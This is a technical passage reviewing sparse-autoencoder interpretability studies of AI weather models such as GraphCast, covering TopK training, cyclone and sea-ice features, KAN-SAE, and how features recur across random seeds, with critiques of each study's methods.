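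They measured the correlation of forecast errors, the alignment scores and the progression from large to small scales in GraphCast and Aurora. Only the scale progression is relevant to the free energy, and only indirectly. A gradient flow should slow down as it approaches equilibrium, but predicting a progression in scale from this requires the additional hypothesis that the largest increments correspond to the largest spatial scales. The progression also has possible explanations that don't require a free energy, such as the dependence of small-scale details on the larger weather systems around them.

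Some of Beylich and colleagues' results fit poorly with a single smooth descent. In the decoded forecasts, Aurora's increments peak again at the start of each stage, and ArchesWeather's become much larger in the last four blocks. Using a different free energy for each stage, or even each block, could reconcile the hypothesis with these results, but it would then predict much less.

A more direct test would check for the symmetry that a gradient flow must have. In suitable coordinates, if a small change to node A's vector alters the motion of node B's, then a small change to B's vector must alter the motion of A's in a matching way. GraphCast's architecture does not force this symmetry, because each connection consists of two one-way edges with separate vectors. Researchers could calculate both effects from the model's derivatives, and a clear mismatch would count against the hypothesis.

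## Sparse dictionaries trained on GraphCast and other models

Principal components are poorly suited to finding rare weather because they favor whatever varies most and cannot outnumber the channels. A sparse autoencoder has neither limitation. It learns thousands of directions, which may overlap, and describes each latent vector with only a few of them. The dictionary can therefore include a direction that matters only in tropical cyclones, even though cyclones cover a tiny part of the globe.

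Geoscientists first tried sparse autoencoders on models much smaller than GraphCast. In *Leveraging sparse autoencoders to reveal interpretable features in geophysical models*, King, Pettersen and colleagues (2025) applied them to networks that classify precipitation and estimate snowfall rates, and found features tied to single quantities such as temperature and fall speed. MacMillan and Ouellette applied them to GraphCast in December 2025.

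### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

MacMillan and Ouellette used a recipe that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) developed for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It starts from the vector $v$ at one mesh node. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per feature, which gives every feature a score. The TopK function keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all others to zero:

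$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v - b)\big)$$

The remaining scores are the activations. The decoder multiplies each of them by the direction of its feature, adds up the results and puts the offset back:

$$\hat{v} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\alpha + b$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Each column has length 1, so an activation measures how much of its feature the vector contains. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset, without labels, to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert^2$. Because each reconstruction can use only $k$ directions, the error is lowest when the directions match patterns that recur in the data.

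A toy example with two channels shows the steps. Suppose that the offset is zero, $k$ is 1, and the dictionary has four directions: $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$, $w_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w_4 = (0.8, -0.6)$. The encoder scores a vector by its inner product with each direction, and the highest score is in bold:

| Latent vector | Score for $w_1$ | Score for $w_2$ | Score for $w_3$ | Score for $w_4$ | Reconstruction |
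|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | **2** | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 0 | **2** | 1.6 | −1.2 | (0, 2) |
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | **5** | 0 | (3, 4) |
| (3, 1) | **3** | 1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | (3, 0) |

If the first channel rises with humidity and the second with the rotation of the air, the third row could represent a cyclone, which combines the two in a fixed ratio. The dictionary has a direction for this combination, so one activation reconstructs it exactly. The fourth row is a mixture that the dictionary lacks, and the reconstruction loses the mixture's second component.

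Raising $k$ to 2 would make the last row worse at first. The two highest scores give $3w_1 + 2.6w_3 = (4.56, 2.08)$, which overshoots because $w_1$ and $w_3$ overlap. The correct activations are 2.25 and 1.25. The encoder has its own weights, rather than a copy of the dictionary, so that training can teach it to allow for the overlap.

The fourth direction never has the highest score, so its activation is always zero, which makes it a dead feature. Small changes to its weights don't affect the reconstruction, so ordinary training doesn't change them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die in this way. They reduced the problem by starting the encoder as a copy of the dictionary, as in the toy example, and by adding an auxiliary loss.

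The auxiliary loss uses the dead features alone to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. According to *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which adapts the recipe to several layers at once, this gives dead features a training signal and brings them back into use. In the last row of the example, the missing part is (0, 1), while the dead feature would contribute $1.8 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (1.44, -1.08)$. Training therefore turns $w_4$ upward. After many such steps, it may have the highest score for some vectors, and from then on the ordinary loss trains it too. The full loss is

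$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert (v - \hat{v}) - \tilde{v} \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde{v}$ is the reconstruction from the dead features. MacMillan and Ouellette set $\beta$ to 1/32 and used the 512 dead features with the highest scores. They counted a feature as dead if it had not been among the top $k$ for the last 5 million node vectors, equivalent to about 122 global maps.

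Older sparse autoencoders penalize the total size of the activations instead of fixing the number of active features. This penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. MacMillan and Ouellette tried this version first but had more trouble with dead features than they did with TopK. A drawback of TopK is that it assigns the same number of features to every node, so a patch of calm ocean gets as many as the eye of a hurricane. Some of the activations at nodes with calm weather may therefore represent very little.

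### MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary

To collect training data, MacMillan and Ouellette ran the full-size GraphCast for one six-hour step from every snapshot in 40 years of ERA5, beginning in 1979. With four snapshots a day and 40,962 nodes, this gave 2.39 billion vectors per layer. They focused on layer 8, halfway through the processor, and trained dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features with $k$ between 16 and 256.

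Most of their results come from a dictionary of 4,096 features with $k = 32$. It has eight features per channel, but fewer than 1% of them are active at any one node. On average, a feature is active at $40{,}962 \times 32 / 4{,}096 \approx 320$ nodes at a time.

Sparser dictionaries had much higher reconstruction error. For each dictionary size, the error fell roughly as a power of $k$. Adding features to the sparsest dictionaries made no measurable difference, possibly because many of the extra features stayed dead. Some of these dictionaries never revived all their features. The error leveled off only when the training data covered at least 20 years of weather.

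A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a separate entry for each, without explaining anything. With $k$ close to 512, almost any set of directions would give a low error. The error curve therefore cannot identify the best value of $k$, and researchers have to look at what the features respond to.

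As with the translators in intermediate decoding, a small error in latent space can still matter for the output. Gao and colleagues tested this in GPT-4 by replacing the original vectors with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. MacMillan and Ouellette measured the error only in latent space, so it is unclear how much of GraphCast's forecasting skill their dictionary captures.

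### Daily and seasonal features

Weather has strong daily and yearly cycles, so MacMillan and Ouellette looked for features that follow them. They averaged each feature's activation over the globe and calculated how much it varied at different periods. The combined spectrum of all features had peaks at half a day, a day, half a year and a year.

The shorter period in each pair comes partly from averaging over the globe. Feature 356, for example, activates over rainforests during the day, most strongly over the Amazon but also over Africa and Indonesia. Daytime comes at different times in these regions, so the feature's global average rises more than once a day. A feature that responds to winter winds in both hemispheres has a global average that peaks twice a year. Half a day is also the shortest period that six-hourly snapshots can resolve.

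Several other features have fairly clear patterns. Feature 342 activates over arid land in the early morning, and feature 3103 does so over ocean basins. Feature 3614 follows the belt of heavy tropical rain near the equator, while feature 2359 covers the dry ocean regions outside it. Feature 655 marks heating over deserts and moves north and south with the seasons. MacMillan and Ouellette also found less interpretable features, including grid-locked ones, whose activations stay on fixed mesh nodes.

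Another dictionary was trained on a GraphCast with random weights to find out which patterns depend on GraphCast's training. Its spectrum also had daily and seasonal peaks, which is unsurprising because GraphCast's inputs already contain these cycles. A daily or seasonal rhythm in a feature is therefore no evidence that GraphCast has learned anything.

MacMillan and Ouellette also compared maps of the 20 most active features from each dictionary. The random network's features mostly covered fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's features looked much more like weather. The difference is encouraging, but they judged it by eye. They did not report whether any feature in the random network's dictionary could detect cyclones, which would have been a stricter comparison.

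### Cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking

Physical events with known locations allow a more objective test. MacMillan and Ouellette used a dataset in which volunteers had outlined tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking events on weather maps. They transferred the outlines for 2019 to 2021 onto GraphCast's mesh and trained a separate logistic probe for each feature.

Each probe has only two parameters, a weight and an offset, so it can do little more than choose a threshold. Because it cannot combine features to make up for a poor one, it tests the feature itself.

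Feature 3243 had the best F1 score for tropical cyclones, 0.48. It was active in all the major cyclone basins and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019. Only about four nodes in a global map belong to a cyclone, while the average feature is active at 320, so almost all of an average feature's detections would be false alarms.

The best single channel scored 0.01. The dictionary is therefore a far better set of units than the channels, but single channels are a weak baseline because they have no special role in the latent space. A linear probe on all 512 channels would be a stronger baseline and might well match or exceed 0.48, since it could learn the best direction from the labels. The autoencoder would still have the advantage of having found its direction without labels. A simple threshold on wind speed or sea-level pressure, tested on the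 same maps, would be another useful baseline.

The best features for atmospheric rivers, long bands of air that carry water vapor out of the tropics, scored lower than those for cyclones. A single channel reached an F1 score of 0.30, higher than the best feature in one of the dictionaries. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that this is because atmospheric rivers are closely linked to water vapor. Lam and colleagues explain that forecasters measure the strength of these rivers by combining humidity with wind speed, and GraphCast has both variables among its inputs and outputs. A channel that roughly follows moisture could therefore score fairly well without representing atmospheric rivers specifically. Scores for different events are also hard to compare because an atmospheric river covers far more nodes than a cyclone, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach.

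MacMillan and Ouellette mapped feature 1820, the second-best feature for atmospheric rivers, because the best one was active in far fewer places. In a February 2019 event that carried moisture from near Hawaii to the western United States, feature 1820 followed the transport of water vapor more closely than the total amount of moisture in the air. This suggests that it responds to more than humidity, though one event is weak evidence. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions later work in which Mathai and colleagues found GraphCast features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers.

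No dictionary had a good feature for blocking, in which a nearly stationary high-pressure system diverts the usual westerly flow for several days. The best F1 score was 0.1. A block is defined partly by its persistence, but GraphCast receives only two weather states six hours apart, so a single latent state may not contain enough information to distinguish a block from a high that will soon move on. The autoencoder also processes each node separately, while a block extends over thousands of kilometers. The low score therefore doesn't show that GraphCast fails to represent the circulation in a block.

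### Feature splitting in larger dictionaries

The best-scoring cyclone features came from dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 features rather than larger ones. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest feature splitting as the reason. A larger dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, such as separate features for Atlantic hurricanes and Pacific typhoons.

Splitting lowers the probe score of a single feature even if no information is lost. If one feature marks every cyclone node and nothing else, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 1. If a larger dictionary splits it into two equally common regional features, each still has a precision of 1, but its recall is only 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. With four such features, the F1 score of each falls to 0.4, even though the dictionary now describes cyclones in more detail.

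*Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* also reports feature splitting, in dictionaries trained on whole documents. But Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally did better on a similar single-feature test covering 61 classification tasks for a language model. Splitting evidently doesn't always outweigh the benefits of size.

MacMillan and Ouellette hypothesize that the larger dictionaries split cyclones into separate features by region, but the results have at least two other possible causes. The larger dictionaries had more trouble with dead features, so they may have needed more training. Chance may also have played a part, since Liu and colleagues found that retraining a dictionary from a different random start can change its best cyclone score considerably. A probe on several features at once could test the splitting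 hypothesis. If it is correct, a handful of features from a larger dictionary should together score at least as well as the single feature from the smaller one, and the regional pattern should be easy to see on a map.

### The sea-ice features

The two features that follow Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, 1710 and 1437, come from this dictionary. Their seasonal correlation with the ice is very weak evidence that GraphCast infers it from other variables. Suppose that ice extent varies over the seasons with a standard deviation of 3 million square kilometers, and that its departures from the normal seasonal course have a standard deviation of 0.6 million. These figures are roughly realistic for the Arctic. A curve that depended only on the date and matched the normal seasonal course would then have a correlation with the true extent of

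$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.98$$

GraphCast could easily produce such a curve from the time of year, which it receives as a sine and a cosine. A weighted sum of the two gives a yearly wave that peaks on any chosen date, so it can match Arctic ice, which peaks in March. A feature that only followed sunlight would have the wrong timing, because the darkest part of winter comes well before then. Many of the 4,096 features are seasonal, so it is not very surprising that one of them has the right timing for each pole. The dictionary from the random network also has seasonal features, and a simple first control would be to check whether any of them match the ice equally well.

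A better test would remove the normal seasonal course from both series:

$$a'(t) = a(t) - \bar{a}(d), \qquad I'(t) = I(t) - \bar{I}(d)$$

Here $a(t)$ is the feature's activation at time $t$, $I(t)$ is the ice extent, and the bars denote averages over all years for the same day of the year $d$. Liu and colleagues used this approach for air pressure around cyclones. To get a smooth seasonal baseline, they included the 30 days before and after the target date in their averages and gave more distant days less weight. The test would then be whether $a'$ and $I'$ are correlated. September 2012, when Arctic ice shrank to a record low, and late 2016, when Antarctic ice declined sharply, would be especially informative.

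If the correlation disappeared, the features would reflect little more than the time of year. If it remained, the time of year could not fully explain it, but temperature could. The Arctic has warmed as its ice has declined, so any feature that responds to Arctic temperature would show a similar trend. Researchers would also need to remove the long-term trend from both series. Even then, temperature could still explain a correlation, because years with little ice tend to be warm near the surface.

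Temperature is harder to rule out than the calendar because it is probably the best evidence of ice that GraphCast has. In winter, the air over open water is much warmer than the air over ice, and ERA5 temperatures reflect this contrast because the physics-based model behind them takes observed ice cover into account. If GraphCast infers the ice, it probably uses this contrast. A correlation with temperature therefore doesn't show whether the feature represents ice or only temperature. To distinguish the two, we would need to test whether the feature follows the ice more closely than temperature alone would allow.

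The position of the ice edge could help to distinguish a sea-ice feature from a general measure of cold. In some winters, the ice reaches much farther south than usual in one sea and less far in another, while the total extent hardly changes. A feature that represents ice should move with the edge in each sea, whereas a general measure of cold should follow a line of constant temperature, which may be some distance from the edge. Researchers could also give GraphCast a different date while keeping the weather fields unchanged. If the activation changed to match the new season, the feature would depend at least partly on the calendar.

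### Labels for the other features

Examining features one by one is slow, and a person looking through thousands of maps will find some convincing matches by chance. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) developed a more systematic procedure for labeling the features in MacMillan and Ouellette's layer-8 dictionary. They calculated how unusual several ERA5 variables were where and when each feature was active. The final labels use four variables: rotation of the air at low levels, humidity, rising air, and the change of wind with height. Each feature's candidate label is the variable most strongly associated with it.

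To find out how often such associations arise by chance, they shifted each feature's pattern east or west around the globe by 127 different angles. This keeps the pattern's size, shape and latitude but breaks its alignment with the weather. A feature gets a label only if its real association is significantly stronger than the shifted ones, after correction for the number of tests, and clearly stronger than its association with the second-best variable. On artificial data with no true match, the procedure labeled only 2.7% of features.

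The procedure is much better than judging maps by eye, but shifting a feature's map also breaks its alignment with land and sea. A feature that always covers the Sahara would probably match low humidity better in its true position than in most shifted ones, even if it responded only to location. Measuring humidity relative to each place's normal level would remove this problem. Gu and Last caution that their labels are statistical associations and do not establish that a feature represents the variable it is named after.

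Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, used a language model to name the features instead. They trained a TopK dictionary on Baguan, a global forecaster from Alibaba, as part of a method for improving its typhoon forecasts. The language model, which can read images, received maps of where a feature was active, along with the corresponding inputs and outputs, and wrote a name and description for it.

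The activation rates raise doubts about the feature names. A feature named for the core of tropical cyclones was active in about 50% of typhoon cases, while one named for fine structure at the edge of the polar vortex, a high-latitude wind system far from most typhoons, was active in 62%. The polar vortex feature may often be active somewhere on the globe whether or not there is a typhoon, or its name may be wrong. Rates for days without typhoons would help distinguish these possibilities, and a test like Gu and Last's would show whether the names are better than chance.

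### KAN-SAE and nonlinear activation curves

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (May 2026) proposed changing the autoencoder itself. Cheon argues that many weather phenomena have thresholds. For example, a heat wave may develop only once a high-pressure system is strong enough, and its effects may level off later. A standard encoder cannot adapt to this because it applies the same simple rule to every feature. In Cheon's comparison version, this rule is ReLU, which leaves positive scores unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

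Cheon's alternative, KAN-SAE, learns a separate curve $\phi_j$ for each feature:

$$z_j = \phi_j\big([W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}]_j\big)$$

Here $x$ is the latent vector, $b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and $z_j$ is the activation. Each curve is a spline, a smooth function made of joined polynomial pieces, and nine adjustable parameters determine its shape. The idea comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn such curves in place of fixed activation functions. The decoder is unchanged, so KAN-SAE still describes each latent vector as a weighted sum of directions, and only the rule for calculating the weights is more flexible.

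The forecaster in this study was SONNY, a transformer that Cheon had developed earlier. It has 20.5 million parameters and a fairly coarse grid of 1.5 degrees. Cheon took 384-channel vectors from its last full-width block on 500 days in 2016 and 2017, a total of 3.6 million. MacMillan and Ouellette had more than 600 times as many. Both of Cheon's dictionaries had 1,024 features:

| | KAN-SAE | Linear version with ReLU |
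|---|---|---|
| Features in use | 95.2% | 55.5% |
| Median correlation between features | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Pairs of features with a correlation above 0.3 | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Variance explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Average total size of activations | 111.4 | 147.4 |

Cheon concludes that KAN-SAE finds a richer dictionary, with about 20% less correlation between features but slightly worse reconstruction. (The medians in the table give a reduction of 17% from the linear value.) The correlations ignore sign. They are computed from each feature's average activation over Europe, so they provide little evidence about whether features overlap in the tropics or the Southern Hemisphere.

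The figures for features in use are not directly comparable, because Cheon defined the term differently for the two dictionaries. A linear feature counts if it ever activates, while a KAN-SAE feature counts if at least one of the nine numbers behind its curve exceeds a threshold, which Cheon chose after looking at their distribution. The study also compares how many days features were active, which avoids this problem. The median KAN-SAE feature was active on 51 of 53 test days, and the median linear feature on only one. But a smooth curve can come close to zero without reaching it, whereas ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, so some of the difference may come from very weak activations. The lower total size of activations doesn't show that fewer features were active, because many small activations can add up to less than a few large ones.

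The linear version was also a weak baseline. Cheon trained it with a penalty on the size of activations and no auxiliary loss, so a large share of dead features would be expected. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features without learned curves, and only 7% were dead. A TopK autoencoder with the auxiliary loss would have been a fairer baseline. Without that comparison, the results do not show that nonlinear curves are necessary.

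Cheon ranked the features by how concentrated their average activation was on the map and examined two in detail. Feature 590 activates mainly over western Europe and peaked on June 27, 2019, at the height of a record-breaking heat wave. Its strongest activation was 2 degrees from the center of the event, while the best match in the linear dictionary was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Feature 590's activation stays near zero in ordinary weather and rises steeply during the heat wave, as expected from the threshold argument.

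Feature 831 activates over the western North Pacific and peaked on September 14, 2018, when Typhoon Mangkhut was most intense. The linear dictionary did equally well here, with both features within 3 degrees of the storm's center. MacMillan and Ouellette also found a good cyclone feature with a linear dictionary. Any advantage of learned curves may be limited to phenomena without such a compact and distinctive shape.

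These case studies show where the features were active during two events, but Cheon gives no precision, recall or F1 score to show how reliably the features detect such events. Feature 590 could respond to any hot summer day in western Europe, and the 53 test days contain too few heat waves to test this. Scores on labeled events over several years would make the two dictionaries much easier to compare with each other and with the one for GraphCast.

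Cheon also searched SONNY's first layer for the origins of the heat-wave feature. Over the 500 training days, one first-layer feature had a correlation of 0.90 with the heat-wave feature, and another had a correlation of −0.90. Cheon interprets them as a circuit in which heat waves strengthen the first and suppress the second. However, the training days cover all seasons, and any feature that rises or falls with the European summer would show a correlation like these. As with sea ice, the first step would be to remove the seasonal cycle and see how much of the correlation is left.

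## How far sparse features recur across seeds, layers and storms

The cyclone feature that MacMillan and Ouellette found in GraphCast comes from a single dictionary. If a second dictionary trained on the same latent states had no such feature, the feature might reflect the autoencoder as much as GraphCast. Dictionaries trained on the same language model can differ considerably, which gives some reason to worry about this. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues trained 80 dictionaries to test how far the problem affects tropical cyclone features in GraphCast.

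### Several dictionaries for the same latent states

Different sets of directions may reconstruct the same latent vectors well with few active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each color and each shape has six features and uses two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A dictionary with one feature for each combination has nine features but uses only one. Training favors the second dictionary because it activates fewer features, even though none of its features stands for "blue" or "square" alone.

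A dictionary for GraphCast could represent a strong Atlantic hurricane with two features, one for the ocean basin and one for the storm's strength, or with a single combined feature. In a TopK autoencoder with 32 active features per node, the combined feature would free one of the 32 to represent something else.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries for GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. Adding certain features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller one had missed some information. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no similar feature in the 768-feature dictionary. Other features in the large dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, it decomposed the feature for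 Albert Einstein into a sum of features that included science, famous people and Germany. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions are approximate, but they make it hard to argue that any one dictionary size gives the correct list of features.

### Different random seeds

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ, because training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both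 times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Not all sparse autoencoders show such low percentages. Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94% of features when they compared dictionaries of the same size. Their autoencoders penalized the size of activations, whereas Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK, which they found more sensitive to the seed. They also found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features. GraphCast's dictionaries use TopK but have only 4,096 features, so we can't predict their percentage from the language-model results.

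Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and measured how often individual features recurred. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in no more than 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to around 8%, where it leveled off. Removing the unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

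Unstable features are not necessarily noise, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different seeds lie in much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two dictionaries describe the same three-dimensional space:

| Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −1)/3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 2)/3 |
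| (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 2)/3 |

The three directions in each dictionary are perpendicular, so either dictionary can describe every vector in the space. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in A and one in B is 2/3, below the usual threshold of 0.7. Comparing individual features would therefore show no overlap, even though the two dictionaries cover the same information.

A single dictionary most needs checking on rare weather. In GPT-2, the unstable features were active at 0.18% of text positions on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Tropical cyclones are much rarer than either. A storm with strong winds extending 200 km from its center covers about ten of GraphCast's 40,962 mesh nodes, or 0.02%.

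### Measuring position, intensity and pressure structure

Liu and colleagues kept MacMillan and Ouellette's recipe, dictionary size and sparsity, and trained five dictionaries with different seeds at each of GraphCast's 16 layers. The training data covered 1979 to 2017, and the test data were 205 tropical cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Neither this version of GraphCast nor the dictionaries had been trained on those storms. The test set has 2,115 six-hourly time steps, with an average of about two cyclones in each.

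To measure position, Liu and colleagues marked the mesh nodes within each storm's footprint, which they took from a global archive of cyclone tracks. The footprint extends as far as winds of 34 knots, the usual threshold for a tropical storm. They compared it with the nodes where a feature had any positive activation:

$$F_1(t) = \frac{2\,|A(t) \cap M(t)|}{|A(t)| + |M(t)|}$$

$A(t)$ is the set of active nodes at time $t$, $M(t)$ is the set of nodes in cyclone footprints, and vertical bars denote the number of nodes in a set. A feature's position score is the median of $F_1(t)$ over all time steps.

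They measured intensity as the largest drop in sea-level pressure within the footprint, relative to the normal pressure for that place and time of year. They rescaled this drop and the feature's highest activation in the footprint so that each ran from 0 to 1 over all storms, then subtracted the pressure value from the activation value. The result, $D$, is zero if the two values are equal and positive if the feature's response is strong relative to the pressure drop.

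A rank correlation between a feature's activation and the pressure drop near the storm measures pressure structure. It is high if the feature is most active where the pressure is lowest. The calculation includes only nodes in the footprint and nodes where the feature is active, so a feature that activates around the edge of a storm but not at its center can have a negative correlation.

In the reference dictionary for layer 8, feature 613 had the highest position score (median F1 0.512). Its median $D$ was 0.180, and its median correlation with pressure structure was 0.644. These values are good evidence that the feature's activation usually coincides with cyclones and follows the shape of their low pressure.

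The intensity measure is less convincing. According to Liu and colleagues, a feature that never activates would have a typical deviation of 0.252, so the typical rescaled intensity is about a quarter of the maximum. A feature whose highest activation in every storm was a quarter of its own maximum would therefore have a small deviation for many storms, even though it could not distinguish a strong storm from a weak one. Correlating activation with intensity across storms would avoid this problem.

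### Why the F1 scores of 0.512 and 0.48 are not comparable

Feature 613's score and the 0.48 that MacMillan and Ouellette reported for their best cyclone feature measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, even though feature 613's looks slightly better. Liu and colleagues call the two results comparable, which is reasonable if meant loosely, since both dictionaries have a feature that clearly marks cyclones.

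MacMillan and Ouellette's probes learned a threshold for each feature, while Liu and colleagues counted any positive activation as a detection. The labels also differ. The wind footprints are probably larger than the volunteers' outlines and therefore easier to overlap. The outlines covered about four nodes per global map, whereas two storms with a radius of 200 km would cover about 20.

The scores also combine the time steps differently. Liu and colleagues calculated F1 separately at each time and took the median, while the earlier score appears to pool the nodes from all times. The following invented example shows how much this can matter:

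| | Footprint nodes | Active nodes | Nodes in both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1, large storm | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Time 2, small storm | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Time 3, small storm | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.4 |
| All times pooled | 28 | 52 | 24 | 0.6 |

The same feature has a median score of 0.4 and a pooled score of 0.6. To find out whether feature 613 is better than the earlier one, researchers would have to test both on the same storms with the same method.

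Feature numbers don't carry over from one dictionary to another. For example, feature 1710 is among the leading cyclone features in Liu and colleagues' reference dictionary, but in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary, feature 1710 tracks Arctic sea ice.

### Hurricane Dorian

Liu and colleagues followed feature 613 through Hurricane Dorian, from August 24 to September 7, 2019. While Dorian was developing, the feature was weak and covered only part of the storm, so its position score was low. As the storm strengthened, the activation became concentrated around it. On September 1 at 18:00 UTC, when Dorian was over the northern Bahamas, F1 reached 0.846 and the correlation with pressure structure reached 0.794. An F1 of 0.846 would result, for example, from a footprint of 12 nodes and 14 active nodes, with 11 nodes in both:

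$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 11}{12 + 14} \approx 0.846$$

The position measure combines all cyclones present at once, and another cyclone, Juliette, was active in the Pacific that day. If Liu and colleagues also combined cyclones in this case study, the scores depend on Juliette as well as Dorian.

Toward the end, the activation faded although the storm still had an area of strong winds. $D$ became negative, meaning the feature was weaker than Dorian's low pressure would suggest. By then, Dorian was moving toward Nova Scotia and losing its tropical structure. This fits a feature that responds to something characteristic of tropical cyclones rather than to low pressure in general. But this is only one storm, and the weak response early in Dorian's life would also fit a simple threshold on the rotation of the air. Comparing the feature's response to tropical cyclones and to winter storms with equally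 strong rotation would help distinguish these explanations.

### The effective number of features

Other features in the dictionary also overlap with cyclones. To measure how widely this overlap is spread, Liu and colleagues calculated an effective number of features. They divided each feature's score $x_i$ by the total to get its share $p_i$, then took

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

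If one feature has the entire score, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1. If four features have equal scores, it is 4. The four features with the highest position scores in the reference dictionary give an intermediate value:

| Feature | Median F1 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 613 | 0.512 | 0.485 | 0.236 |
| 1710 | 0.203 | 0.192 | 0.037 |
| 1290 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.031 |
| 881 | 0.154 | 0.146 | 0.021 |
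| Total | 1.055 | 1 | 0.325 |

The effective number is 1/0.325, or about 3.08, but only one cyclone feature, 613, has a high score. The others contribute to the effective number because their scores are not negligible compared with 613's. Only the relative sizes of the scores matter, so four useless features with an F1 of 0.01 each would have an effective number of 4.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the effective number over the whole dictionary, using the 3,589 features for which all three measures had a value. They did the same for the top four features in each of the five layer-8 dictionaries:

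| | Whole reference dictionary | Top four features, range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 18.5 | 3.08–3.94 |
| Intensity | 703.1 | 2.57–3.97 |
| Pressure structure | 59.5 | 1.16–2.88 |
| Overlap of position and pressure structure | 4.38 | 1.39–2.88 |

The value of 18.5 for position comes partly from a long tail of low scores. Most features have a median F1 below 0.1, but there are thousands of them. Working backward from the effective number, the scores of all features must add up to at least

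$$\sqrt{18.5 \times (0.512^2 + 0.203^2 + 0.186^2 + 0.154^2)} \approx 2.59$$

Feature 613 therefore has at most a fifth of the total, even though it is by far the best single feature. The value of 703.1 for intensity probably results more from the lenient measure than from hundreds of features representing cyclone strength.

For the last row, Liu and colleagues took the smaller of each feature's two shares, one for position and one for pressure structure, and calculated how concentrated these overlaps are. The low value of 4.38 means that a few features account for most of the overlap, but it doesn't indicate how large the overlap is. Among the top four features, 613 and 881 correlated positively with pressure structure, while the other two correlated negatively.

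Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as distributed but partially bundled, meaning that several features relate to each property of a cyclone and a smaller group relates to both position and pressure structure. Some bundling would be expected whatever GraphCast does internally, because a cyclone's center is by definition an area of low pressure, so a feature that is strongest there will tend to score well on both measures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the physical connection between these properties from the way GraphCast represents them, or from the effects of the autoencoder.

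### What recurs across the five trainings

Each of the five layer-8 dictionaries has a feature that overlaps with cyclones, with the leading feature's median F1 ranging from 0.345 to 0.512. Its lead over the second-best feature ranges from 0.027 to 0.308, so in at least one dictionary the second-best feature does almost as well. In another comparison, for seed 50112, the leading feature for position was not the one most strongly correlated with pressure structure.

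The reference dictionary is at the favorable end of all these ranges, with the highest leading score, the largest lead and the lowest effective number for position. Its seed is the first of five consecutive numbers, so Liu and colleagues may well have chosen it before they knew the scores. But the Dorian case study and the whole-dictionary values both come from this dictionary, and a typical one would probably show a single cyclone feature less clearly.

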